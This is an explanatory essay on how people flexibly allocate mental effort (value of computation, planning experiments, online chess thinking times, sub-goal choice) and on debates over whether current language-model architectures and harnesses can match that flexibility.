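# Human flexibility in allocating mental effort, compared with AI systems

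## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

People can adjust how hard they think and what they think about. Someone playing a game may answer one move immediately and study the next for ten minutes, work first towards an easier intermediate position, or give up a line of attack without following it to the end. Psychologists and cognitive scientists study this capacity as part of how the mind controls its own activity, and computer scientists study a similar problem in machines, which also have limited time and memory. In a dispute about artificial intelligence, some take the human capacity as evidence that current AI designs cannot match people at general problem-solving, while others take it as evidence that a machine could do what people do, or do it better.

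Recordings of people playing unfamiliar games show this capacity in practice. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose games come with no rules and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys or mouse clicks to try, and must work out the rest. In one game, a participant clicked repeatedly without seeing how to move objects along their tracks, then discovered that the arrow keys moved them. In another, a player identified a green spot as the likely goal well before reaching it and headed towards it. A third player thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work that way. A fourth planned to place an orange object and then a yellow one, but moving the yellow one also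 moved the orange one out of place, so the player worked out a new sequence that brought both to their targets.

Such reversals are common. Across 144 games, Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 attempts that failed to reach a goal or an intermediate goal, and players recovered from 916 of them. That rate somewhat overstates how often people recover, because the dataset includes only completed games.

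This example involves three abilities. The first is deciding how much to think, and about what. The second is managing sub-goals, which are intermediate states that a player aims for because they make the final goal easier to reach. Getting the orange object into place was a sub-goal, and the player changed the plan around it after seeing how the two objects moved together. The third is ruling out strategies, as with the supposed pipe. The recordings give more direct evidence about sub-goals and abandoned strategies than about the amount of thinking, because Liu and colleagues classified what players said and did but reported no measure of how long they thought before a move.

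### Cognitive flexibility and the executive functions

Psychologists' usual tests of cognitive flexibility are much narrower than the term itself, which seems to cover all of this. In *Executive Functions*, Diamond (2013) defines it broadly as changing one's perspective or approach to a problem and adjusting to new demands, rules or priorities.

The best-known test of cognitive flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the computerised version in *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility*, the screen shows four cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow squares and four blue circles. The participant matches further cards, one at a time, to these four. The correct rule may be colour, number or shape, and the participant has to work it out from being told whether each match was right or wrong. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes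 without warning. A flexible participant adapts to the new rule within a few cards.

Every decision in this test is a choice among four cards, with no set time limit and no need to look ahead. A good score shows that a person gives up a rule once it stops working, but it shows little about whether that person can tell which of two chess positions deserves five minutes' thought. The two abilities therefore need separate terms. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between rules, goals or ways of thinking when the situation calls for it. Allocation of mental resources is deciding which thoughts to have, in what order and for how long, when time and memory are limited. Both are involved when a plan fails. *Development and validation of a self-report questionnaire to assess executive functions* describes people who switch easily as able to abandon poor plans and pursue the same goal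 by other means. *Set-shifting and task-switching make differential contributions to divergent thinking in adolescence* notes that cognitive flexibility has no universal definition, and some researchers would split it into separate abilities.

Cognitive flexibility is one of the executive functions, the control processes people use when acting on habit or instinct would be a mistake. Diamond counts three core executive functions. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and work with it, and inhibition is the ability to override a strong impulse or a distraction. Cognitive flexibility builds on both and develops later in childhood. Reasoning, problem-solving and planning build on all three.

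Allocation of mental resources has no separate entry in this scheme. It fits best with planning and draws on all the core functions. A player has to keep the position and the likely replies in working memory, and has to abandon a plan that is failing. Players also have to hold back the first move that comes to mind until they have considered another. Diamond lists this under inhibition, as not giving the first answer when a little more time would produce a better one.

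In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) tested how closely switching, inhibition and the updating of working memory are related. They gave 137 college students several simple tasks for each function and used a statistical method to extract what those tasks had in common. The three functions were moderately correlated but clearly separable. The students also took more complex tests. Scores on the Wisconsin cards were most closely related to switching, while scores on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one, were most closely related to inhibition. A person can therefore be good at changing rules and mediocre at a puzzle that seems to call for planning. "Human flexibility" covers several abilities, and any comparison with machines has to specify which of them it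 concerns.

Human flexibility also has limits. Diamond describes three-year-olds who can sort cards perfectly by colour or by shape but cannot switch from one to the other, even though they know the new rule. Adults can switch, but they respond more slowly whenever the relevant feature changes, however much warning they have had.

### Why a player cannot consider everything

A search tree is a standard way to picture the choices open to a player. The root is the current position. Each possible move is a branch to a new position, which has its own branches for the replies. One move by one player is a ply, so a move and its reply make two plies. Depth is how many moves ahead a player looks, and in a two-player game it can be counted in plies. Breadth is how many alternatives the player considers for the next move. Pruning is dropping a branch without examining the rest of it.

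A decision tree grows quickly as decisions are added. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), gives the general rule that N decisions with K options at each allow K^N different sequences. There are K ways to make the first decision, K ways to continue from each of those, and so on. With ten options at each decision, six decisions allow a million sequences and twelve allow a trillion.

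Kuperwajs and colleagues use a variant of tic-tac-toe called four-in-a-row as a test case. Two players take turns placing tokens on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the winner is the first to get four in a row in any direction. Here the number of options falls by one with each ply, because each token fills a square. The first four plies allow

36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720

sequences. Nobody can have won by then, since each player has only two tokens on the board, so all of these sequences are possible. A person who examined one every second, without sleeping, would need more than sixteen days to choose an opening move on this basis. Some sequences reach the same position by a different order of moves, but merging them still leaves 353,430 positions, and two further plies raise the number of sequences to about 1.4 billion. For the whole game, Kuperwajs and colleagues put the number of positions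 in which play is still going on at about 1.2 × 10^16. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would take some 139 days, and four-in-a-row is a small game next to chess.

A player therefore has to select which sequences to examine, and this involves trade-offs. A player willing to examine about 1,300 sequences could cover every possible move and reply, which takes 1,260 sequences but looks only two plies ahead. By considering just three candidates at each turn, the same player could look six plies ahead with 729 sequences, but might leave out the best move at the start. Which is better depends on the position and on how well the player picks candidates.

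The metalevel problem, as Kuperwajs and colleagues call it, is deciding whether to extend the tree and in which direction. A more general term is metareasoning, which means reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a common measure for it is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from more thinking minus a penalty for the resources that thinking uses.

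The search-tree picture fits games with known rules best. The player with the orange and yellow objects did not know what the branches were and learned where one led only by taking it. In an unfamiliar game, a player has to discover the tree while searching it, so some of the effort goes into experiments.

### Language models, reasoning models and harnesses

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Every token takes another pass through the network, so a longer chain of thought means more computation. The architecture is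 the fixed design of that computation, as distinct from what the network has learned and from the software around it, which is called the harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes the harness as a program that organises the calls to the model and determines what information the model receives and retains, which actions it can take, how the system recovers from failure, and how much computation it uses.

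That last item matters because part of the allocation of effort may take place outside the model. Lehmann and Vahdati cite results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where the score combines levels completed with how few moves the model needs compared with people. The model scored 38.3 in a simple harness and 100 in harnesses that people had developed for these games. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence of a limit in the architecture, and a high score may be due in good part to the engineer's work. Lehmann and Vahdati point out that if a person has to redesign the harness for every new task, the engineer's understanding improves but the system's own capacity to adapt does not.

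### The two arguments

The claim that human flexibility exposes a limit of current AI has no canonical statement. Its parts turn up in different places, usually as motivation for some technical proposal. A reasonable reconstruction is this:

1. People allocate their thought flexibly: they decide how much to think, manage sub-goals and rule out strategies.
2. General problem-solving requires this flexibility.
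3. Current AI architectures lack it.
4. Therefore AI systems with these architectures cannot match people at general problem-solving.

*Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025) makes claims close to premises 1 and 3 in contrasting language models with human experts. It says that experts judge how difficult a problem is, break it into parts, ignore what is irrelevant and direct their attention to suit, whereas existing methods for making language models run efficiently have no comparable way to schedule effort. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) calls this problem "cognitive rigidity". Models without a chain of thought act by reflex at every step of a task, including those that need a strategy, while reasoning models deliberate at length at every step, including the routine ones. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) likewise says that models lack the ability to match reasoning effort to difficulty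 and uncertainty.

None of this work draws the conclusion in line 4. *Think Fast and Slow* proposes a way to train models to vary their depth of thought from step to step, and *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* surveys methods with the same aim, some of which involve training the model and others controlling it while it runs. Their criticism is about what models currently do. To support the conclusion, "lack" in premise 3 has to mean that the architecture rules the ability out, not merely that a model has not learned to vary its effort.

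Premise 2 gets less defence than the others. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its benchmark, offers some support by defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a wasteful problem-solver falls short even if it eventually succeeds. But the Foundation's measure of efficiency counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning between them, so a system that thought far too long before each good move would still get a perfect score. Premise 2 could therefore mean that general problem-solving requires efficient action or that it requires efficient thought, and evidence for the first need not support the second.

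The opposing argument starts from the same observation about people. It too is a reconstruction:

1. Human brains allocate thought flexibly.
2. A brain is a physical system with finite speed, memory and energy.
3. Whatever information-processing one finite physical system can do, a suitably designed machine can do as well.
4. Therefore a machine can allocate its computation flexibly.

Those who expect machines to do better add that a machine need not share the brain's limits. Kuperwajs and colleagues similarly note that engineers can design AI planning algorithms purely for performance, without respecting the constraints of the human mind. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Someone who thinks human thought involves more than information processing will reject that premise or deny that it applies here. Even a reader who accepts it will not learn from it which machine would have the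 ability or when anyone might build it.

The two conclusions are compatible, because some other machine could match people even if no system with a present-day architecture ever will. They conflict only if "cannot" in the first argument covers every possible machine, or if "a machine" in the second includes the language models now in use.

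## How people decide how much to think

Both arguments start from the observation that people allocate their thought flexibly. Researchers can test whether people adjust how much they think, but they need a standard for how much thinking a decision warrants, because more is not always better. A chess player who spends five minutes on the only legal move wastes time they may need later. The usual standard is the value of computation.

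### When another thought is worth having

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, trace this standard to artificial intelligence research, and in particular to work that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991 on how a program should spend limited computing power. Russell and Wefald treated each computation as a decision in its own right, to be judged by its costs and benefits like any other. In symbols, the value of a computation c is

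VOC(c) = E[ maxₐ U(a | b′) ] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

The player's current beliefs are b, and b′ is what the player will believe after carrying out c. U(a | b) is the expected worth of action a given beliefs b, and maxₐ gives the expected worth of the best action. The player does not know what c will reveal, so E averages over the possible results.

Suppose a player has two moves. Move A is worth 5. Move B is worth either 0 or 12 with equal chance, so its expected worth is 6. A player who stops thinking now should choose B and can expect 6. A player who first works out where B leads will find half the time that it is worth 12, and take it. The other half of the time B is worth 0, and the player takes A instead. The expected result is

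½ × 12 + ½ × 5 = 8.5

Checking B therefore adds 2.5. If the effort of checking subtracts 1, the net value is 1.5 and the player should check. If it subtracts 3, the net value is −0.5 and the player should play B without checking.

Now suppose B is worth 0 or 4. The player is still unsure about B, but A is better either way, so checking cannot change the move. Thinking is useful only if it might lead the player to a better choice, so greater uncertainty about B makes no difference as long as its best outcome stays below 5. A move worth −100 or 4 is far more uncertain than one worth 0 or 12, but checking it is still a waste of effort.

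### Thinking as a series of decisions

Deliberation usually takes many steps, and the result of one step affects which step is worth taking next. The standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. For a piece on a board, the states are its positions and the actions are its moves.

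A meta-level Markov decision process applies the same description to thinking. The states are now beliefs, such as a search tree that the player has partly explored. The actions are computations, plus one special action, which is to stop. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, define the rewards for planning as follows:

r(b, c) = −λ for any computation c

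r(b, stop) = maxₚ V(b, p)

Each computation subtracts a fixed amount λ from the player's total. When the player stops thinking, they receive the expected value V of the best plan p, given what they then believe. V is the sum of the rewards along the plan, using the true reward for places the player has examined and the average reward for the rest. The optimal way to think maximizes the expected total, which is the value of the chosen plan minus λ for each computation.

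Finding that optimum takes a lot of calculation. As a shortcut, early researchers in metareasoning proposed judging each computation as if the player had to act immediately afterwards. The example with moves A and B used this rule, which gave the right answer because only one check was available. With more checks available, a player following the rule can stop too early.

Suppose A is again worth 5, while B now consists of two steps, each of which gains 4 or loses 4 with equal chance. B's expected worth is 0. Checking a step costs 0.1. If the first step turns out well, B's expected worth rises to 4, which is still less than 5. A single check can therefore never change the choice, and a player who looks only one computation ahead takes A without checking anything. But one time in four both steps go well, and B is worth 8. A better policy is to check the first step, give up on B if it is bad,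 and check the second step if it is good. Before costs, this gives

¼ × 8 + ¾ × 5 = 5.75

Under this policy, the player makes one and a half checks on average. After subtracting 0.15 for those checks, the player can expect 5.6 instead of 5. The first check is worth making because it might lead to a second.

Resource rationality is the view that a mind is rational if it makes the best use of its limited computation. As a theory of planning, it predicts that people's thinking will roughly follow the optimal way to use that computation. The idea that people adapt their decisions to their own limits goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Ecological rationality, another school that took up Simon's idea, also studies simple rules that work well in particular environments, but it rejects optimality as the standard. Callaway and colleagues keep optimality as the standard because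 an optimal model predicts which rule people should use in an environment that nobody has tested yet.

### Making planning visible

Researchers can't directly observe how people plan in their heads, and choices alone are weak evidence because many different lines of thought lead to the same move. Callaway and colleagues therefore designed a task in which people had to do part of their planning with a mouse. Participants guided a cartoon spider through a web, making three moves from the centre outwards. Sixteen places in the web each hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Clicking on a place revealed its value, but participants had to wait three seconds between clicks. They could stop clicking at any time and move the spider. The clicks stood in for steps of thought, and the delay for the time and effort each step takes. The web had only eight possible routes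 but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so the clicks carry far more information about planning than the routes do.

Callaway and colleagues compared the optimal model with 48 combinations of simpler rules. Each combination used one of three search orders. Breadth-first search examines all the first moves before any second moves, depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another, and best-first search continues whichever route looks best so far. The researchers could combine each order with any mix of four rules for limiting the search: stop on finding a good enough route, stop when the best route is far enough ahead of the runner-up, drop routes that look bad, and look only a certain number of moves ahead. They also tested the shortcut that looks one computation ahead, and random clicking.

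In the first experiment, 95 people planned 25 routes each. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per route than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. Optimal planning in this web looks much like best-first search, and 81.5% of people's clicks were on a route that was currently best or tied for best, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. People also stopped for approximately the right reasons. They were more likely to stop when the best route was good, and more likely still when it was well ahead of the next best, but the size of that lead affected their decisions much less than it would under the optimal model.

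The optimal model best described 45 of the 95 participants, and a version of best-first search best described another 41. Because best-first search is nearly optimal in this web, the experiment cannot show whether people were adapting to the task or always plan that way.

A second experiment, with 298 people, separated these possibilities by changing where the large gains and losses were. Participants now chose among four separate paths of five steps each. In one version, large values could occur only at the first step of a path, so it made sense to look at the start of every path, as breadth-first search does. In another, they occurred only at the last step, which was worth +20 two-thirds of the time and −40 otherwise, so the best strategy was to follow a path to its end and ignore the small gains and losses on the way. In the third, the values were equally variable at every step, and best-first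 search did well. Each group's clicks matched the search order that suited its version. Participants checked distant consequences when the large sums were there, although people often neglect such consequences.

In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere in the web, so they could also plan backwards from the end. When the largest values were at the end, they usually looked there first. When values were equally variable everywhere, several orders were equally good under the optimal model, yet people strongly preferred to start near the spider and work outwards. In that version, 92.4% of their clicks were on places whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. This habit reduced their performance only slightly, and it also appeared in a fourth experiment, where 93 people played travel agents who had to find a cheap route across an island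 and typed in city names to see hotel prices. Only 7.2% of their searches skipped ahead to a city they had not yet reached in planning, and they skipped ahead more often when doing so was more valuable.

In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the optimal model described people better than any mixture of the simpler rules. The exception was the version of the second experiment with equally variable values, where best-first search with a rule about the runner-up fitted better. This is strong evidence that people can match the amount and direction of their planning to a task, but this task made doing so easier. Every revealed value stayed on the screen, so working memory hardly mattered. The web was small and its rules were fixed and known. Participants also practised on many problems of one kind and saw their score after each, which people can rarely do when they plan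 in daily life.

### Thinking time in online chess

Chess lacks most of these aids. Russek and colleagues studied 12.49 million games (519 million moves) that people played in 2019 on the website Lichess, which records how long each player takes over each move. The players had practised by choice, and nobody had designed the positions to suit a theory.

To estimate how much a player could gain by thinking, Russek and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish. It searches a tree of moves and replies to a chosen depth and scores the positions at the end. The researchers took the move that Stockfish preferred after a search of depth 1 as a stand-in for what a player would do without planning. They treated a search of depth 15, at which Stockfish plays above grandmaster level, as the truth. The benefit of computation in a position is

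ΔU = U(m₁₅) − U(m₁)

where m₁₅ is the best move according to the deep search, m₁ is the move that the shallow search prefers, and U is the chance of winning after a move as judged by the deep search. In one position, the shallow search has Black's queen take a pawn. The deep search finds that this leaves the black king open to an attack that begins with a rook sacrifice and ends in checkmate, so the benefit of thinking is large. When both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

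Players took longer over positions with a larger benefit, under all eleven of the site's standard time limits. In games with one minute per player, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero, and in games with ten minutes per player, about 6.7 seconds longer. These differences are large compared with the time players usually spend on a move, but they are averages over very many moves, and a player's time on any single move is much harder to predict. Within a single player's game, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was only about 0.1 to 0.2. It was higher for stronger players, though the researchers describe that difference as modest.

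One problem with ΔU as an account of what players respond to is that a player who knew it would already know the best move. Russek and colleagues calculated a second measure, the expected benefit, which assumes that the player has only a rough idea of how good each candidate move is and that thinking removes the uncertainty. This measure predicted thinking times better than ΔU did. It also explained why players sometimes think hard and then play the move they first thought of. Several moves may look close in value, and the player cannot know beforehand that the first will turn out best. Even in positions where ΔU was zero, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher.

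The cost of thinking in chess is mostly time on the clock. Russek and colleagues measured it from results, by counting how often players won with a given advantage on the board and a given number of seconds left. If V(T, U) is that winning rate with T seconds left and advantage U, then spending t seconds to gain ΔU is worthwhile as long as

V(T − t, U + ΔU) ≥ V(T, U)

Each additional second a player uses is more valuable than the last, and seconds are more valuable when few remain. A player following this rule would think longer about positions where thinking has a larger benefit, but each increase in benefit would add less time than the one before. Human thinking times show the same pattern, and people also think longer in games with more time, as the rule implies. However, the rule also implies that players should speed up steadily as their clock runs down, whereas people were slowest in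 the middle of the game. Russek and colleagues suspect that people move quickly early on because they have decided on their openings beforehand.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues studied two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times in games from 2022 and 2023. By Stockfish's measure, thinking had no benefit in one position and a benefit equivalent to about 15 percentage points in the chance of winning in the other. Players with more time thought for longer in both positions, but the increase was much steeper where thinking helped. Extra time led to better moves only in that position, and the improvement levelled off after the shortest time limits. Because the comparison is within the same position, the results can't be explained by slow games containing harder positions, but players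 choose their own time limits, so those in slower games may differ from those in faster ones. Two positions are also a small sample of chess.

The follow-up also compared weaker and stronger players. Stronger players thought for less time but chose better moves. In the position where thinking helped, weaker players gained most from a longer time limit, while stronger players already did well under the shortest one. This fits the earlier finding on playing strength, because a strong player can think less overall while directing more of that thinking to the positions that need it. A long pause is therefore a poor sign of good judgement about when to think. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that in an earlier four-in-a-row experiment, people given more time per move searched deeper but played no better.

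### Planning less when outcomes are random

Chess and the spider's web involve no chance once a player has chosen a move. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026), 300 people planned in games with a known amount of randomness. The player moved down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each row and collecting points. Every chest had a label from 1 to 9. For 100 participants, some labels were meaningless, and those chests gave a random number of points. For another 100, the labels were accurate, but chests further down could change value after each move. For the last 100, the game sometimes reversed the player's choice, so pressing left moved the player right. Participants always knew how likely these random events were, and the researchers varied the probability over five levels.

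In all three versions, people spent less time on their first choice as randomness increased. The value of computation implies this pattern, because comparing routes by their labels cannot improve the choice when every label is meaningless, just as checking a move worth 0 or 4 could not.

People's choices were less orderly than their timing. Lei and colleagues fitted a range of models to these choices, and the best ones added up the labelled points along a route as if they were certain. In these models, participants looked a fixed number of rows ahead whatever the randomness, but chose the side that looked better less consistently as randomness rose. So they seem to have saved effort by being less careful about small differences, rather than by looking less far ahead. They could have saved more. Someone who calculated expected values correctly would have ignored the labels when they were meaningless,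 and would not have cared which key to press when the result was a coin toss, but the participants were less indifferent than that.

People do change how far ahead they plan under other kinds of pressure. The review of planning research by Kuperwajs and colleagues describes a task in which participants traced the most rewarding path through discs of different sizes scrolling down a touchscreen. When this became too demanding, people planned fewer steps ahead or updated their plan less often, but did not become less precise. Lei and colleagues cite further studies in which planning depth varied with the demands of the task and with how taxing a person found mental effort. People can probably adjust their effort in more than one way, such as by planning fewer steps when time is short or by no longer trying to choose between similar plans when the world is unpredictable.

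Uncertainty shortened thinking in the treasure game and lengthened it in chess, but the two kinds of uncertainty differ. A chess player who is unsure which move is best can find out by thinking, whereas a player of the treasure game can't work out whether the game will reverse the next key press. Lei and colleagues expect people to work harder when doing so can reduce their uncertainty enough to justify the effort.

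### Is the standard usable, and can anything fail it?

This standard may seem impossible to apply, because estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, which takes time and effort. The player should apparently first work out whether the estimate is worth making, and before that, whether working that out is worthwhile, and so on without end. Even the first step is demanding, since the meta-level problem for the spider's web, with its sixteen hidden numbers, has more than four billion possible states of belief. If people had to solve it before clicking, the effort would far outweigh anything they could win in the game.

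The usual reply is that people follow rules instead of making the calculation, and that these rules give similar results with little effort. Russek and colleagues say they are describing what players' thinking times achieve, and they leave open how players achieve it. A player might have learned that exposed kings and hanging pieces mean a position deserves a long look, much as a chess program learns to score positions without searching ahead. Applying such a rule takes almost no time, and the effort of learning it is spread over thousands of games. The review by Kuperwajs and colleagues describes another possibility, in which a player searches to a certain depth and then relies on habit to estimate the value of what lies beyond. The player then decides whether to search further by quickly estimating how likely new information is to change the move.

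This reply stops the regress, but it limits what the theory can claim. Learned rules depend on experience, so people should be better at judging the value of thinking in familiar kinds of problems than in unfamiliar ones. No one has yet identified the rules. One obvious candidate, looking one computation ahead, did badly in the web experiments, both at earning points and at predicting people's clicks. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people learn good strategies from experience, but add that nobody understands how they could do so as quickly as the participants did.

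Another worry is that resource rationality can make any behaviour look rational. Researchers can't directly observe how much a player minds the effort of thinking, so they choose a figure for it after seeing what the player does. In the first example, they would put that figure below 2.5 for a player who checks move B and above 2.5 for a player who doesn't, so both would count as rational.

This is correct for a single choice, but a cost that stays fixed over many choices rules out a good deal. No positive cost can justify checking a move worth 0 or 4 when A is worth 5. A single cost also can't explain a player who declines to check a move worth 0 or 12, where the gain is 2.5, and then checks one worth 0 or 8, where the gain is only 1.5. To guard against overfitting, Callaway and colleagues set each participant's cost using some of that person's trials and tested the model on the others.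 Apart from allowances for random error, the optimal model had only this one adjustable number, while the simpler rules it mostly outperformed had between three and nine in total. The chess study goes further because it estimated the cost of time from winning rates, without using thinking times. However, the researchers still needed one adjustable number to convert Stockfish's search times into human ones before they could predict average thinking times.

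The worry is stronger when a prediction fails. The optimal model did not account for people's habit of planning forwards, so Callaway and colleagues added a term for it and suggested that planning out of order takes extra effort. That explanation is plausible, because in ordinary life people often cannot tell which situations they could reach until they have thought through the steps that lead there. But if researchers could add a new kind of mental effort after every failure, the theory would predict nothing. The added term did help in the travel-agent task, which was new to the participants and looked quite different from the web. The optimal model predicted people's searches best when it included the term, but did worse than plain breadth-first search when it did not. The evidence for this extra effort would be stronger if someone measured the effort of planning backwards directly, as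 Russek and colleagues did for time.

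## How people break a game into sub-goals and keep track of them

The tasks in which people planned so efficiently were short. The spider's routes had only a few steps, and participants only had to decide which places to check. In a longer game, checking one step at a time takes too long even for a player who chooses each check well, so people often pick a point along the way and plan towards that first.

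A sub-goal is a point that a player tries to reach on the way to a final goal. According to *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing*, reaching a sub-goal brings no primary reward of its own, whereas a player wants a final goal for its own sake. In chess, checkmate is the final goal and winning the opponent's queen is a sub-goal. A sensible player drops that sub-goal on seeing a checkmate that doesn't need it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing, such as looking at captures first, and it doesn't have to specify a state to reach. A habit is an action that a person repeats because it worked before, without considering where it leads this time, such as opening every game with the same pawn. A player may use a heuristic to pick a sub-goal, and a route to a sub-goal may become a habit with repetition.

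### Means-ends analysis

Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell developed the classic account of how people set sub-goals, which is closely tied to a computer program. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the program, and their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) applied the same ideas to human thought. They called this way of setting sub-goals means-ends analysis.

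*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes a method called means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and sets a sub-goal of removing it. The solver then looks for an action that reduces that difference. If something blocks the action, removing the obstacle becomes a further sub-goal. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car would reduce, but the car needs a new battery. To get one from a repair shop, the parent has to contact the shop, and so looks for a telephone.

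The same pattern appears when people think aloud while solving the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with discs and pegs. Anderson quotes a player who wanted to move disc 4 to the third peg. Disc 3 was in the way, so it had to go to the second peg, but disc 1 was blocking that peg. The player therefore moved disc 1 to the third peg, even though disc 4 had to end up there. That move makes sense only to someone who remembers two unfinished sub-goals. Anderson also reports that the time people take to make a move correlates strongly with the number of sub-goals they have to set first.

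People dislike moves that make the position look less like the goal, even when the only solution requires them. Anderson calls this preference difference reduction and argues that it usually helps, because most problems can be solved by moving towards the goal. Difference reduction depends on judging similarity well, and people learn which differences matter as they learn a kind of problem. Means-ends analysis also requires some idea of the goal and of what each action does. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games had to work out both, so a player who headed for a green spot was acting on a guess that reaching it would help.

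Newell and Simon used sub-goals to program computers as well as to describe people, so using sub-goals can't by itself distinguish human thought from a machine's. Any difference has to be in how well people or machines choose sub-goals, or in how they manage several.

### What a good midpoint saves

Suppose a player has three options at each step and the goal is ten steps away. A search of every ten-step sequence covers

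3¹⁰ = 59,049

sequences. If the player knows a place halfway along a good route, two five-step searches are enough, and together they cover

3⁵ + 3⁵ = 243 + 243 = 486

sequences, less than a hundredth as many. Most of the saving comes from the even split. A sub-goal two steps from the start leaves eight steps to search, for a total of 9 + 6,561 = 6,570 sequences.

A badly chosen midpoint lengthens the route. If it is six steps from the start and eight from the goal, the player searches 729 + 6,561 = 7,290 sequences and then walks fourteen steps instead of ten. This is still much less searching than with no sub-goal. But if the sub-goal is three steps in the wrong direction, leaving the goal thirteen steps away, the player searches 27 + 1,594,323 = 1,594,350 sequences and walks sixteen steps, which is worse than searching for the goal directly.

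A longer route can be worth taking if it requires less information to complete. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", a technique that mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker who heads straight for a bridge in fog may reach the river without knowing which way to turn. If the walker instead aims well to the left of the bridge, they will know to turn right at the river.

### Weighing the route against the planning

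*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of task decomposition, or dividing a task into parts, based on this trade-off. Its example is a person who has to get from work to the post office, a trip they rarely make directly. Going by way of a familiar café may take a little longer, but the route is easier to work out.

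The model has three levels. At the lowest, a search procedure finds a plan π from a state s to a sub-goal z and takes time t to do so. The worth of that stretch is

R(s, z) = E[ −length(π) − t ]

where E averages over the plans and times that the procedure may produce. At the middle level, the player chooses a sequence of sub-goals leading to the final goal g. The worth of being at s is

V(s) = max [ R(s, z) + V(z) ]

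where the maximum is over all available sub-goals z and the goal itself, and V(g) = 0. At the top level, the player chooses the set of sub-goals Z to have available. Its value is the average of V over all the journeys the player might have to make, weighted by how likely each one is. A good set therefore has to serve many journeys, as a café in the middle of town might.

In the ten-step example, if examining each sequence takes one unit of time, searching directly has a value of −10 − 59,049 = −59,059. The good midpoint has a value of −496 and the fourteen-step detour −7,304, so even the detour is better than no sub-goal. If examining a sequence took only a hundred-thousandth of a unit, the direct search would have a value of about −10.6 and the detour about −14.1, so searching directly would be better than taking the detour.

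The best sub-goals also depend on how the player searches. A player who wanders at random can take longer if they have to stop at a midpoint first, because they would often reach the goal without passing through the midpoint.

Correa and colleagues first compared theories on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. One rival theory, from *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway and colleagues, 2014), is that people divide a task so that they can describe its best solutions as briefly as possible. Another is that people infer which places form clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. Neither theory bases sub-goals on how much effort planning takes. Many earlier experiments used networks with an obvious bottleneck, such as a single link between two halves, where all these theories predict much the same sub-goals.

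The researchers randomly selected 30 networks from the 1,676 that suited their design. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, the analysis included the 806 who navigated efficiently enough. Each person learned one network by making 30 longer journeys, with some very short ones in between. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so their distance on the screen did not show how close they were in the network. Participants could see only the connections from their current location, apart from occasional views of the whole map. They then answered questions about ten journeys. One version asked which place they would set as a sub-goal, and another asked only for a place they would visit along the way.

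The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random choice did. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better.

| Account of how people choose | "Sub-goal" question | "Visit along the way" question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Places that lie on many shortest routes | 5,598 | 4,666 |
| Planning cost, with a search that goes gradually deeper | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Planning cost, with breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 |
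| Briefest description of the best solutions | 3,930 | 3,073 |
| Clusters of places | 3,679 | 3,056 |
| Places the person had visited most | 3,223 | 2,673 |
| Planning cost, with random wandering | 687 | 1,822 |

The planning-cost model did better than its theoretical rivals when it used a sensible search procedure, but a simple heuristic, choosing places that lie on many shortest routes, did better still. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this heuristic as a shortcut. Finding the best sub-goals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task, and a shortcut would address that problem with their model. However, the heuristic and the model make similar predictions, so the results don't rule out that people favour well-connected places for some other reason.

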